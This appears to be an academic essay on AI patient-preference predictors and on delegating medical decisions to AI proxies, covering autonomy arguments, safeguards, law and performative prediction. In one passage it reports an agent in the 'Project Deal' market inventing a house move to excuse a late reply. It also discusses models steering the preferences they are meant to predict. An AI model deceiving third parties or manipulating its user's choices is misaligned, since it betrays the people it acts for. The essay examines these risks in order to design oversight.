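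He doubts a different diagnosis, that the board has violated your autonomy by treating your preference as if your age, education and marital status had caused it. This diagnosis has some appeal because people form and revise their preferences for reasons, and they don't like to be told that they refuse a treatment because they are unmarried graduates in their thirties. But suppose he learns that National Public Radio (NPR) listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, and brings wine to a host who listens. He need not assume that the radio made her like wine, or that she has no taste of her own. She may feel insulted if he tells her only "I know you listen to NPR", but she has little left to complain about if he adds that he wanted to bring something she would like and used a statistic to guess.

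The strong form of Stephen John's objection, as Earp and colleagues describe it, is that decisions for someone who has lost capacity should use only reasons, values and evidence that she considered or would have considered. A religious woman might accept a prediction based on her faith but resent one based on her age, even if both predicted the same treatment. The milder form allows that getting the treatment she wants is also part of respecting her autonomy. A predictor that uses her age may then respect her autonomy in one way and fail to respect it in another, and there is no neat formula for weighing the two.

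Mainz finds the defence of the PPP by Jardas and colleagues convincing against these earlier objections. Defenders point out that a predictor uses a patient's age as evidence of what she would choose, not as a reason to give her one treatment or the other. They also argue that the treatment becomes part of her life, but someone else's grounds for selecting it do not. A patient with a feeding tube, for example, lives with the tube whether her husband or a regression equation predicted that she would want it.

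### Whether agreeing to the method removes the objection

All these arguments concern patients whom nobody can consult about the method. The organist can agree to it beforehand, which removes much of the objection. Having agreed, she can't reasonably take the use of statistics as an insult. She can also address most of John's concern by forbidding the use of her age, though this might make a real model less accurate.

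If the model uses thousands of correlations, she can't review them all, but she can still give general permission, as she might let a wine merchant choose a case without explaining each bottle. John might reply, correctly, that she has then endorsed a method without endorsing the grounds for B. Still, a competent adult can surely decide to care more about getting the right treatment than about how the model finds it.

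But agreeing to the method doesn't give the organist reasons for B. Suppose her daughter asks why she is giving up six months of expected survival. If the organist decided for herself, she can say that she couldn't bear to stop playing. She can't offer her daughter the model's grounds as reasons if it relied on her shopping habits. She can look for reasons afterwards and may find good ones, but then she is doing some of the deliberating she had hoped to avoid.

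This matters most when a treatment needs the patient's continued cooperation. Hieronymi recalls Sartre's gambler, who treats his decision to quit as settling the future, though he must keep to it every time he passes the tables. If B requires six monthly visits, the organist may want to stop after the third. If she chose B herself for the sake of her playing, she can remind herself of that reason, which helps her more than a correct prediction that she would have chosen B.

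### Whether only a person can respect a person

Starke and Jox would object even to a model that understood her reasons perfectly. They argue that respecting someone's autonomy depends on the outcome, how the decision is made and what kind of agent makes it. In their view, autonomy requires personhood, which involves consciousness, subjectivity and free will. They conclude that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, in a relationship where each recognises the other.

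They also point out that a mistaken diagnosis often comes to light later, but nobody can check afterwards whether an end-of-life decision was correct. Whoever decides must live with the responsibility, which a model cannot do. They fear that relatives, professionals and patients will hand their judgment to "digital twins" to escape this responsibility, including when the patient still has capacity.

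The argument has some force for an unconscious patient. If relatives leave everything to a model, there may be nobody who tries to understand the patient and accepts responsibility for the choice. The organist, however, has taken responsibility by appointing the model, and her doctors respect her by carrying out her instructions. The model itself doesn't have to respect her. Her doctors would also respect her by opening a sealed envelope on the day she named and following the instructions inside, even though an envelope, like the model, has no consciousness or free will.

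Recognition may still be valuable for its own sake. If the choirmaster listened to the organist for an evening and then said, "You'd never forgive yourself for giving up the organ", she would have the comfort of being understood, whether or not he was right. A model can't give her that if understanding requires a mind. McFarland (2025) complicates the comparison by noting that patients in AI-powered psychotherapy have been more willing to disclose personal information to AI systems. McFarland argues that this challenges the idea that AI tools are fundamentally incompatible with respect for autonomy, but doesn't claim it proves that they respect it. Some people may explain themselves more honestly when no other person is listening. That could make a model better informed about the organist, but she might still want the choirmaster to know her.

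### What a hard choice can teach

Deliberating might also affect the organist herself, which the objections so far leave out. Daus (2025), in *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, argues that autonomy is valuable not only for satisfying preferences but also because it lets people work out which of their preferences have more value in themselves and live accordingly, which Daus calls living integrally. Drawing on existentialist philosophy, Daus claims that contemplating death encourages this by reminding people that their time is limited. If so, a P4 could satisfy a patient's preferences more accurately but also let her and her relatives avoid contemplating her death, which would have taught them what matters.

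This argument applies even if the model is perfectly accurate. The model picks the treatment the organist would have chosen after a week of thought, but during that week she might also have realised that she wanted to train a successor, or that she was tired of protecting her daughter from bad news. Nobody asked the model about either, and a correct prediction that she would choose B won't lead her to those realisations.

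Daus's claim about death is more doubtful. Some people see their lives more clearly when they are gravely ill, but others are too frightened, exhausted or sick to think. The organist appointed a model partly because fear was distorting her judgment. She still faces death when the model selects her treatment, and she may reflect on it better without a deadline for deciding. The Singapore study gives Daus some indirect support, since most participants revised their stated priorities while working through scenarios. But the scenarios were imaginary, so a person might gain much of the benefit of deliberating while preparing the model, before any real emergency.

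### Reasons to leave a choice to someone else

The case for deliberating can also rule out too much, because people make most of their choices without deliberating. They take the same route to work, let a spouse plan the holiday and keep the pension fund their employer picked. Someone who weighed every such choice would have little time for the things she cares about. If the organist would rather spend her week practising Bach than reading about side effects, her priorities are at least as clear as those of a patient who reads every leaflet.

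Choosing who or what will decide can itself take careful thought. The organist may have thought harder about her values when writing her instruction than a patient does when choosing between A and B in a 20-minute appointment. This defence doesn't apply when someone appoints a model just by ticking a box on an admission form.

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argues that having another option doesn't always make people better off. Choosing well takes time, effort and information. A person who has a choice can also be held responsible for what happens, and others can pressure her to choose as they wish. The organist's daughter can beg her to take A only because the choice is hers. If she couldn't choose, they might have a better week together.

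Dworkin's point also applies to offering a proxy. Once a hospital offers one, a patient who refuses it and then panics may blame herself, or her family may tell her she should have used it. Adding the option can therefore harm people who would have preferred never to think about it.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin goes further and allows that someone who wants to do whatever the doctor orders can be as autonomous as someone who wants to evaluate the orders herself. He thinks autonomy depends on whether a person can reflect on her desires and accept or change them in light of her deeper values. If he is right, the organist need not become less autonomous by following a model, as long as she has considered whether she wants to be someone who follows one. This is a good answer to the objection that she must deliberate about A and B to govern her own life, but she may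 still give up something of value, as a monk may when he freely chooses obedience.

### Groceries, marriage and the organist's treatment

What she gives up depends on why the choice was valuable to her. In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), T. M. Scanlon starts with the example of ordering from a restaurant menu. He usually wants his dinner to depend on his own choice because he is a good judge of what he will enjoy. His choice is in effect a prediction of what he will enjoy, so he would have less reason to choose for himself if someone else could predict it better.

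But Scanlon also wants to pick his own furniture and write his own lectures, even if a decorator or a talented student could do better, because he wants the results to reflect his taste and thought. Choices that people normally make for themselves can also matter because if others take one away from an adult, they may imply that she is incompetent or a child.

A repeat grocery order has almost none of this extra value. Suppose a woman spends 20 minutes a week choosing much the same 40 items. A perfect model would save her about 17 hours a year, and she would lose nothing she cares about. She might do better with a model that predicts what she will be glad to have eaten, because one that predicts what she would choose would also order the biscuits she always regrets. Someone who loves planning Sunday dinner could keep doing that and leave the routine items to the model.

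A marriage proposal is at the opposite extreme. Suppose a man's model predicts correctly that he would decide to propose after another month of thought, and he has authorised it to send the proposal when its confidence is high enough. The message his partner receives is accurate about what he would decide, but she would be right to say that he hasn't proposed. She wants, in part, for him to have considered a life with her and chosen it, and a proposal also offers a commitment that he will have to keep himself. Someone who is certain of the outcome can still have a decision to make, as in one of Hieronymi's cases, where a person is sure she will marry her partner and knows exactly why. People can leave much of the selection to others, as in the many families where parents or a matchmaker find the spouse, but the couple still have to give their own consent and make their own promises.

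The choice between A and B can resemble either case, depending on the patient. A patient with no strong feelings about her fingers may want only the better result, which a perfect proxy would give her. Using the proxy would not imply that she was incompetent, because she handed over the choice herself. But a hospital that offered proxies only to its older patients might well imply that they were incompetent.

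For the organist, choosing B could also be a final act of devotion to the instrument she has played for forty years. Appointing the predictor expresses some of that devotion, because she wrote in her own words that her playing mattered above all. But she wrote that before she knew which treatment it would lead to, so she can say that she gave up six months for the organ only if she chooses B herself.

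## Setting which decisions the model may take and when it must ask

The organist may want to choose between treatments A and B herself but be glad to let the model make smaller decisions. The scope of its appointment therefore needs to list the decisions it may make alone, the ones it must bring to her first and the ones it may not make at all. "My health care" is too broad an entry, because it covers both the time of a blood test and whether doctors should try to restart her heart.

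### Listing and sorting the decisions

She could start by keeping a diary for two weeks and noting every decision that somebody asks her to make. Her doctors can add the ones they expect over the coming year. She should describe each decision narrowly enough to picture all the possible results, so "one of these three anti-sickness drugs" is a better entry than "medication". For each entry, she then considers how much she would lose by a wrong choice, whether she could undo it, whom else it affects, how much evidence the model has about her preferences in such cases, and how much it matters to her to choose for herself. Her answers might look like this:

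| Decision | Loss if wrong | Can she undo it? | Who else it affects | Evidence about her preferences | Does it matter that she chooses? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly groceries | Small | Yes, next week | Nobody | Years of orders | No | Model decides |
| Times of hospital visits | Small | Usually | The choir, on some days | Her calendar | No | Model decides, within limits |
| One of three anti-sickness drugs | Moderate | Yes, within days | Nobody | Practice questions | A little | Model decides, she can veto |
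| Selling her second piano | Moderate | No | A pupil who practises on it | One old letter | Somewhat | She approves first |
| Treatment A or B | Large | Partly | Her daughter | Letters, diaries, practice questions | Very much | She decides |
| What to tell her daughter about the illness | Large | No | Her daughter | Little, and it conflicts | Very much | She decides |

She can't fill in the last column by adding up the others. If making a choice herself matters enough to her, she makes it, however good the evidence is. A patient who cares less about her hands might let the model pick between A and B. The safeguard a decision needs depends mostly on the stakes and whether the decision can be reversed. A badly chosen anti-sickness drug means a few bad days before she switches, so a veto is enough, but she can't get the piano back once somebody has bought it.

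Effects on other people need separate treatment, because a prediction of her preferences is no evidence of theirs. A model could predict with certainty that she wants to sell the piano without having any information about the pupil who practises on it. She may also be held responsible for what the model does. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 bars people who used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

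Sorting decisions one at a time can hide their combined effect. Postponing one infusion by three days to suit the choir may be harmless, but postponing all six could end her treatment more than two weeks late. She therefore also needs limits on totals, such as a monthly budget or a maximum number of postponed visits.

The law of England and Wales already sets similar limits on attorneys, the people someone appoints under a power of attorney to decide for her. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney for health can accept or refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. An attorney for money can give away her property only in reasonable amounts, and only to charities she might have supported or to people connected with her on occasions such as birthdays and weddings.

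### Weighing the burden of choosing against the risk of a mistake

For the decisions she is willing to hand over, a simple formula can compare the cost of delegating with the cost of choosing. Let *p* be the probability that the model's choice is one she would endorse on reflection, and *q* the probability that her own choice is. *L* is what she loses by a choice she would not endorse, *v* is the value she loses by not choosing herself, and *c* is the burden of choosing. (In this formula, *c* no longer stands for months of expected survival.) If she measures *L*, *v* and *c* in the same unit, delegation is better when

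(1 − *p*)*L* + *v* < (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*.

Suppose she must pick one of two rehabilitation programmes, and she measures each harm by the days of good health she would give up to avoid it. A wrong choice counts as 10 days, and not making the choice herself counts as 1. The model has a 70% chance of making a choice she would endorse, and she has an 80% chance. Delegating has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 1 = 4 days. Choosing for herself has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2 days, plus the burden of deciding. If that burden is 1.5 days, the total is 3.5 and she should make the choice herself. If it is 3 days, the total is 5 and she may delegate.

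The condition is equivalent to *c* > (*q* − *p*)*L* + *v*. In the example, she should delegate if the burden of choosing is more than 2 days. Whether higher stakes count for or against delegation depends on who is the better judge, because *L* multiplies the difference between her judgment and the model's. If she is the better judge, raising *L* from 10 to 100 raises the break-even burden from 2 days to 11. But if panic reduces her *q* to 0.5 while the model's *p* stays at 0.7, higher stakes favour delegation, and she should delegate even if choosing is no burden.

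Being able to reverse a choice lowers *L*. If she could change programmes after a week, so that a wrong choice lost her 2 days instead of 10, the break-even burden would fall to 1.2 days. A burden of 1.5 days, previously too small to justify delegating, would then be enough.

The formula depends on *p*, which is hard to estimate. After 20 test questions, a *p* estimated at 0.7 could plausibly be as low as 0.48 or as high as 0.85. At the low end, the burden would have to exceed 4.2 days before she should delegate, and at the high end half a day would be enough. She can only guess at *q*, and someone who is tired of making decisions may underrate her own judgment. The formula is most useful when all plausible values give the same answer. It also omits other people's losses, so she has to consider those separately.

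### If the final say is a right

The formula treats not choosing as a harm that a large enough burden of choosing can outweigh. Suppose a hospital estimates that choosing would take 50 days of good health from a very anxious patient. Under the formula, the hospital should give her decision to the model, even if she wants to make it herself. Most people would find that outrageous. Raising *v* to 60 doesn't solve this, because an even more anxious patient could still lose the decision.

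If the final say is a competent person's right, nobody may take it from her because she uses it badly or suffers from having it. Enoch's right to the salt at dinner doesn't weaken if his daughter becomes a better judge of his health. Florida's law on medical decisions similarly makes a patient's wishes "controlling" while she has capacity, with no exception for patients who find deciding painful (Florida Senate, *Capacity of principal; procedure*, 2023).

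The organist can still exercise such a right by appointing a proxy. She may use the formula to work out whether she wants to delegate, but the hospital may not use it to delegate for her. Someone who believes that she can't give this right away would let the model only advise her, however burdensome she finds the choices. That seems too strict for groceries and appointment times, but more plausible for an operation.

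### What agents bought and sold for 69 people

*Project Deal* (2026) gives some idea of what happens when competent people hand over a whole class of decisions. It describes a week-long market in second-hand goods among 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. A separate Claude agent for each person then posted listings, haggled and closed deals, with a budget of $100. Nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, though they were volunteers trying out their own employer's product.

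By the formula, this is a good use of a proxy. The median price was $12 across the four versions of the market that Anthropic ran. Suppose an agent is right 50% of the time, its owner would be right 90% of the time, and a wrong purchase wastes the whole price. Delegating then adds an expected loss of 0.4 × $12, or $4.80, per purchase. Many people would pay that to avoid half an hour of haggling.

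One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The board matched his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second one. Knowing what someone likes is therefore not enough for a high *p*, which depends on whether he would endorse the purchase. In another exchange, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, and one of the agents excused a late reply by inventing a move to a new place. A proxy's scope should therefore also cover what the model may tell other people on its owner's behalf.

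The participants were also poor at judging how well their agents had done. In two versions of the market, Anthropic secretly ran some of the agents on a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. It sold one broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model got $38 for it from the same buyer. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one version and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred what they got with the weaker one. An owner's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that her proxy is doing well. She would need a comparison, such as the price another model could get for the same bike.

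### Safeguards and how they fail

Anthropic notes that agents in the real world should not work without human involvement in this way. The most obvious safeguard is to require the owner's approval before the model acts. But if 49 of the organist's 50 approval requests are about groceries and appointment times, she may well approve the fiftieth, about her chemotherapy, without reading it. That could be worse than no approval step, because her doctor would believe she had considered and agreed to the treatment.

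Even someone who reads carefully may not judge independently. Participants in the Singapore study by Sim and colleagues accepted nine of the 19 recommendations that contradicted their own first answers. People who see a recommendation before making their own choice might accept even more. The organist could guard against this by always choosing first, but then she would be doing the work she hoped to avoid.

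In the rehabilitation example, the patient loses an expected 3 days to the model's mistakes if it acts without her approval. If she catches half of them and never rejects a choice she would have endorsed, the expected loss falls to 1.5 days, so checking is worthwhile as long as it takes her less than 1.5 days. If she approves without reading, the expected loss stays at 3 days. A hospital can help by keeping requests rare and having a person ask her about the important ones.

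**A waiting period with a veto** requires less of her, since the model's choice goes ahead unless she objects. But it doesn't protect her if she misses the message, and it is a poor fit for some reasons for appointing a proxy. If the hospital gives the organist, who dreads deciding, four days to object to B, she spends them knowing that she could still change the result, and her daughter has that time to beg her to do so. A longer period makes her more likely to see the message, but some treatments can't wait.

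**A confidence threshold** lets the model act alone only if it gives its choice a probability above, say, 80%. The model's confidence may be misplaced, especially if it relies on what most patients prefer and the patient is unusual. A developer can check this by counting how often she agreed with choices to which the model gave a probability of about 90%. But with only 20 test questions, there might be very few such choices.

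A threshold can also return the wrong decisions to her. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 55%, and a mistake would shorten her life by about two months. The expected loss is 0.45 × 2, or 0.9 months. For another decision, the model is 90% confident, but a mistake would shorten her life by 24 months, so the expected loss is 2.4 months. An 80% threshold returns the close choice between A and B, which she may have been most eager to hand over, and lets the model make the riskier choice alone. If she limited the expected loss to one month, the model could choose between A and B but would have to return the other decision. This limit depends on the model's estimate of the loss as well as its confidence, so an error in either could lead the model to make a serious mistake without asking her.

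The patient should set the limit herself, because a hospital may have its own interests. Refolo and colleagues summarise a study of 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using predictors for incapacitated patients. One concern raised in the study was that predictors could be used to limit expensive treatments. A hospital could do this without altering any prediction, by requiring less confidence when the model selects the cheaper option.

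**Mandatory return of unfamiliar cases** means the model hands back any choice unlike those in the person's practice questions, however confident it is. A developer can easily apply this rule to numbers. If the organist's practice questions covered differences in risk of up to 10 percentage points, a choice involving 20 points goes back to her. New kinds of case are harder to detect. A model that treats numb fingers and numb toes alike won't return a choice about her fingers, even if her practice questions covered only toes. The rule might also have missed the duplicate snowboard, since it closely resembled something its owner had bought before.

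If the model returns a case to her and she doesn't answer in time, her treatment could stall. She should therefore say in advance what her doctors should do then, for instance wait or follow her oncologist's advice.

### What 15 people wanted from a proxy

Sim and colleagues also asked their participants how much power such a model should have, though for a time when they could no longer decide for themselves. The researchers held four workshops with people who had personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Participants worked through the five resuscitation scenarios as if they were training a system that might later represent them, then discussed it in groups of three or four. Six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act for them.

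Several participants could imagine a legal proxy that acted without human approval. One woman said this would be better than no decision, and sometimes better than relatives who "want you to live no matter what". She also preferred it to a doctor, because she believed the law would require a doctor to attempt resuscitation. Another woman hoped doctors would follow the wishes she had recorded while clear-minded, and not let emotions prolong her life. One man's experience helps explain the appeal. His mother had wanted a quiet death, but he told the doctor the wrong thing in the panic of her last hours.

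A widow chose resuscitation in most of the scenarios, although she knew that it often fails, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. Another participant suggested that the system could act as an "independent assessor", so that the decision would not fall on them. The widow's case makes it harder to sort decisions by their effect on others, because her children's peace of mind was part of what she wanted for herself. A model based only on her comfort would have refused resuscitation for her.

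Other participants wanted a human to approve the system's decisions. One woman trusted the system because she had trained it, but she wanted a witness because the process felt "so cold when it's just me and the bot". A man said he could trust only the doctor for now. Another man had agreed with the prototype in four of the five scenarios, but he thought a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Developers therefore can't assume that people who usually agree with a model want it to have authority.

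One participant imagined the system making "the wisest decision possible" when nobody else was around, but he also suggested that it should give its opinion and let a person decide. These views are compatible if the system needs a person's sign-off only when someone is available to give it.

The researchers note that human sign-off depends on relatives and professionals, who may be in short supply, and that a legal proxy would need new regulation. They think that over the next five to ten years it is more feasible for the AI to act as an advocate, presenting the patient's recorded values to the people who decide. They did not report how many participants favoured each arrangement, and the participants were a small, well-educated group facing imaginary decisions. The organist can also sign off herself, an option the participants were told to imagine losing.

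### Who can legally decide for a competent person

A model could act as a legal proxy only if the law allowed someone to appoint it. The Florida Senate's *Definitions* (2024) defines a patient's surrogate as "any competent adult" whom the patient expressly designates to make health care decisions. In England and Wales, an attorney for health must be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation, a company authorised to act as a trustee, can be an attorney for property but not for health. None of these provisions mentions software, and their wording is hard to read as including it.

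The two jurisdictions differ on whether even a human agent can take over a competent patient's health decisions. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an attorney can make decisions about the patient's welfare only if she lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes that she does. The government's guidance, *Use a lasting power of attorney*, likewise says health attorneys may decide only when she can't. Powers over money, however, can apply while she still has capacity, as The Transparency Project's *Lasting powers of attorney in the news a more detailed explanation* notes.

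The Florida Senate's *Designation of a health care surrogate* (2025) lets a patient make her surrogate's authority "exercisable immediately", without any finding of incapacity. She must sign the designation in front of two adult witnesses, and the surrogate can't be one of them. The form in the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) has one box to initial for immediate access to her health information and another for immediate power to make decisions.

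In Florida, the organist could appoint the choirmaster now and let him choose between A and B this week. But if she has capacity and disagrees with him, her decision takes precedence. Her doctors must also clearly explain the treatment plan to her before they begin or change it. This is close to a notice with a veto, and it leaves little room for an arrangement in which she never learns which treatment she is getting.

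She might tell the choirmaster to follow the model. The Florida Senate's *Responsibility of the surrogate* requires a surrogate to follow the patient's instructions and to make only decisions he believes she would have made. The choirmaster can do both if the model's prediction convinces him, but the two duties conflict if the model selects B and he is sure she would have chosen A. In England and Wales, the document that appoints an attorney can't give him the power to appoint a substitute, so he could not pass his authority to a model even after she had lost capacity.

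The organist may not need a legal agent, because she can give her own conditional consent to whichever treatment the model selects. Florida's definition of informed consent requires a general understanding of the procedure, the medically acceptable alternatives and the substantial risks, and her doctors could explain these for both treatments beforehand. It is less certain that a court would accept consent that depends on a model's output.

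Some American legislators want to explicitly deny AI systems legal personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that an AI system is not a person and bar it from owning property or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill's sponsor wants to stop AI from holding power of attorney or making medical and financial decisions for someone else, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban marrying AI systems granting legal personhood*. The bill has reached a third committee hearing, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports a similar proposal in Oklahoma and lists Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri among the states where legislators have passed or proposed such laws.

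A ban on legal personhood for AI would confirm that the organist can't name a model as her surrogate. It wouldn't obviously stop her from telling her doctors to follow the model's choice, since she could also tell them to follow a coin flip.

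## Keeping the model in line with a person who changes

Even if the organist is free to tell her doctors to follow the model, it may no longer suit her a year after she tested it. Her views may shift, the company that supplies the underlying language model may replace it, or living with a model of herself may change what she wants. Any of these would make her old test result outdated, though the last can make the model look more accurate.

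### Finding out what has changed

Suppose she appointed the model in January, when she would have given up 40 months of life to be certain of keeping the feeling in her fingers. A year later, arthritis has made playing painful and she has her first grandchild. She would now give up only 20 months. That is below the threshold of 30, so treatment A suits her better, but a model built from her old letters still selects B.

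To detect this, the developer should keep an exact copy of the January model, the test questions, and the answers that she and the model gave. At each retest, the developer puts the old questions to her and to the current model, and adds new ones that she answers before seeing any prediction. The results would typically look like this:

| What has changed | Model's answers to the old questions | Her answers to the old questions | Agreement on new questions |
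|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Same | Same, apart from her usual inconsistency | About the same |
| Her views | Same | Different, often on one subject | Lower |
| The base model | Different | Same, apart from her usual inconsistency | Usually lower |
| Her views, under the model's influence | Same | Closer to the model's predictions | Same or higher |

These patterns are rough, and several changes can happen at once. Her test-retest consistency is the baseline for judging later changes in her answers. If she normally repeats 17 of 20 answers after two weeks, three different answers after a year are little evidence that her preferences have changed.

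The developer can measure the model's influence more directly by hiding its predictions for a random half of her routine choices. If she agrees with the model 85% of the time when she sees the prediction and 65% of the time when she doesn't, seeing it raises agreement by roughly 20 percentage points.

### A new base model with different defaults

A change of base model is easy to miss, because the organist's letters, her instruction and the name on the screen can all stay the same. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four language models two patient cases, one from oncology and one from cardiology. Each case came with no stated preference or with one of 12, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini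 3 Pro averaged 2.0. A hospital that switched from GPT-5.2 to either of these models could therefore get a different recommendation for a patient who hadn't changed.

All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. (Basu also gives a range of 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit the study's own index.) When a preference clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the right direction, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so only 62.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 was slightly less responsive to the patient's values when it had to list them before answering.

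These percentages may not hold elsewhere, because they come from two cases, each run once, with models rating their own recommendations. A small shift can also be correct if the medical evidence leaves little room for preference. Still, a developer should check whether the values a proxy mentions affect its choice, for instance by reversing the organist's values in the prompt and seeing whether the model still selects B.

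### How a forecast can make itself accurate

A performative prediction, such as a video recommendation that shapes the viewer's taste, isn't always self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a traffic service that predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers switch to it and fill it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made reliable economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Let *R*(*p*) be the outcome when someone announces the forecast *p*. If *R* is continuous and both *p* and *R*(*p*) lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast satisfies *R*(*p*) = *p*.

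To apply this to the organist, imagine that without any forecast she would choose B in 55% of cases like hers, and that an announced probability pulls her towards it:

*R*(*p*) = 0.55 + 0.8 × (*p* − 0.5)

A model trained on the organist's unprompted answers predicts that she will choose B 55% of the time. When she hears this forecast, she chooses B 59% of the time. The developer retrains the model on her new answers, the forecast rises to 59%, and she moves to about 62%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a model's predictions help produce the data for its next round of training. With repeated retraining, the organist's figures approach 75%, where the forecast matches her behaviour exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never show the model to be wrong. Her records would show a perfect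 forecast, although it is 20 points above the rate at which she would choose B without hearing one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also separate learning about people from steering them. A model's error after release equals its error on people as they were, plus the change in error that comes from its effect on them. If a model always predicts B for the organist, its error on her unprompted choices is 45%. If hearing the prediction makes her choose B 80% of the time, the error falls to 20%:

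0.20 = 0.45 + (0.20 − 0.45)

The whole improvement of 25 points comes from steering. The model has learned nothing about her.

Even strict tests can miss this. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecast can pass every such check, even within any group of people, and still explain none of the variation in what they do. For example, a patient might be so suggestible that she chooses B with whatever probability the model announces. A model that always announces 50% would be perfectly calibrated for her, and one that always announces 100% would never be wrong, but neither would contain any information about her.

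If the organist's agreement with her model rises from 70% to 90%, the model may have become better at predicting her answers, or she may have conformed to it. Only answers she gives without hearing its predictions can help show which happened, and even those may reflect a prediction she heard last month on a similar question.

### What people did when an AI had "predicted" them

Hiding the prediction until she answers may not be enough, because people sometimes choose differently just because they believe a prediction exists. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 people, using an adaptation of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about someone whose choice has already been predicted.

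Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or Box B alone. The researchers told them that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take Box B alone. Participants didn't know the prediction and couldn't change what was in the box, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. But someone who treats her choice as a sign of what the AI predicted may expect $3 from taking Box B alone and only $1 from taking both.

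In the first two studies, 41% to 45% of people who heard about an AI took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% of those told that a random device had filled it. In the pooled results, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39. The researchers conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. This probably overstates its influence, since some people gave up the dollar even when the device was random.

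How much participants lost by taking only Box B depended on the prediction. If the AI always predicts that people will take Box B alone, those who take both boxes get $4 and the others get $3. With about 43% taking one box, average earnings are 10.7% lower than if everyone took both. If it always predicts that people will take both, those who do get $1 and the others get nothing, so average earnings are 42.9% lower.

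No AI was predicting anything. Some participants first answered eight questions from a chatbot that ended by claiming to know what they would do next, but this made no measurable difference. On average, participants guessed that the AI would be right about 62% of the time. Even for someone who treats her choice as a sign of the prediction, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only if the AI's accuracy *p* is above two thirds (3*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*)). People who took one box were no more confident in the AI than people who took both, so confidence alone doesn't explain their choice.

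Predictions made by people can have this effect too. In another study, with imaginary job offers, phone plans and freelance work, people made the equivalent of the one-box choice 26.7% of the time when an AI had predicted their choice, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. The choirmaster might therefore influence the organist at least as much as a model would.

In the last study, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Although its predictions never changed, its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who faced the two-box prediction increasingly took both boxes. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that these participants kept finding Box B empty and learned to take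 the dollar.

The organist earns nothing by matching her model in a retest, so any effect on her may be weaker. The developer can reduce the effect further by mixing in questions for which no prediction exists and telling her that the retest includes them.

### New options and unwanted steering

A model's influence can also be welcome, for instance when it produces an option its owner hadn't considered. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each deciding between two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Most of them talked for at least seven minutes with simulations of themselves 30 years older, which had an aged version of their face and a copy of their voice. Each simulation described how one choice had turned out. One group also talked with a future self who had taken a third option,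 such as becoming a professor of bioengineering, which the system had generated from the participant's goals.

In that group, 8 of 40 people (20.0%) came to prefer a third option, compared with 1 of 37 (2.7%) in a control group who thought the decision over by themselves. The control group received no new suggestion, so a good idea from a friend might have had the same effect. The researchers also designed every future self to describe a good outcome, and they recorded the choices soon after the conversation, before anyone had acted on them.

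The simulations could also influence people's preferences. Participants who met only one future self switched to its option about two to three times as often as the control group, although these differences may be due to chance. Among those who met a future self for each of their two options, 34.2% changed their preference, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

If the organist asks whether to sell her second piano, a model might suggest lending it to the pupil who practises on it. Even if she is delighted, that doesn't show that the model predicts her well, because she had no view on lending the piano until the model suggested it.

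Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, worry that a language model meant to clarify a patient's values might steer her "toward certain value hierarchies" or resolve her uncertainty too early. For example, the order of its questions could suggest how much comfort she should give up for another month of life. People sometimes form their values by making a choice, and a premature answer takes away that opportunity. *Accountability for large language models in health care* adds that answers that sound confident and seem complete can strengthen these effects.

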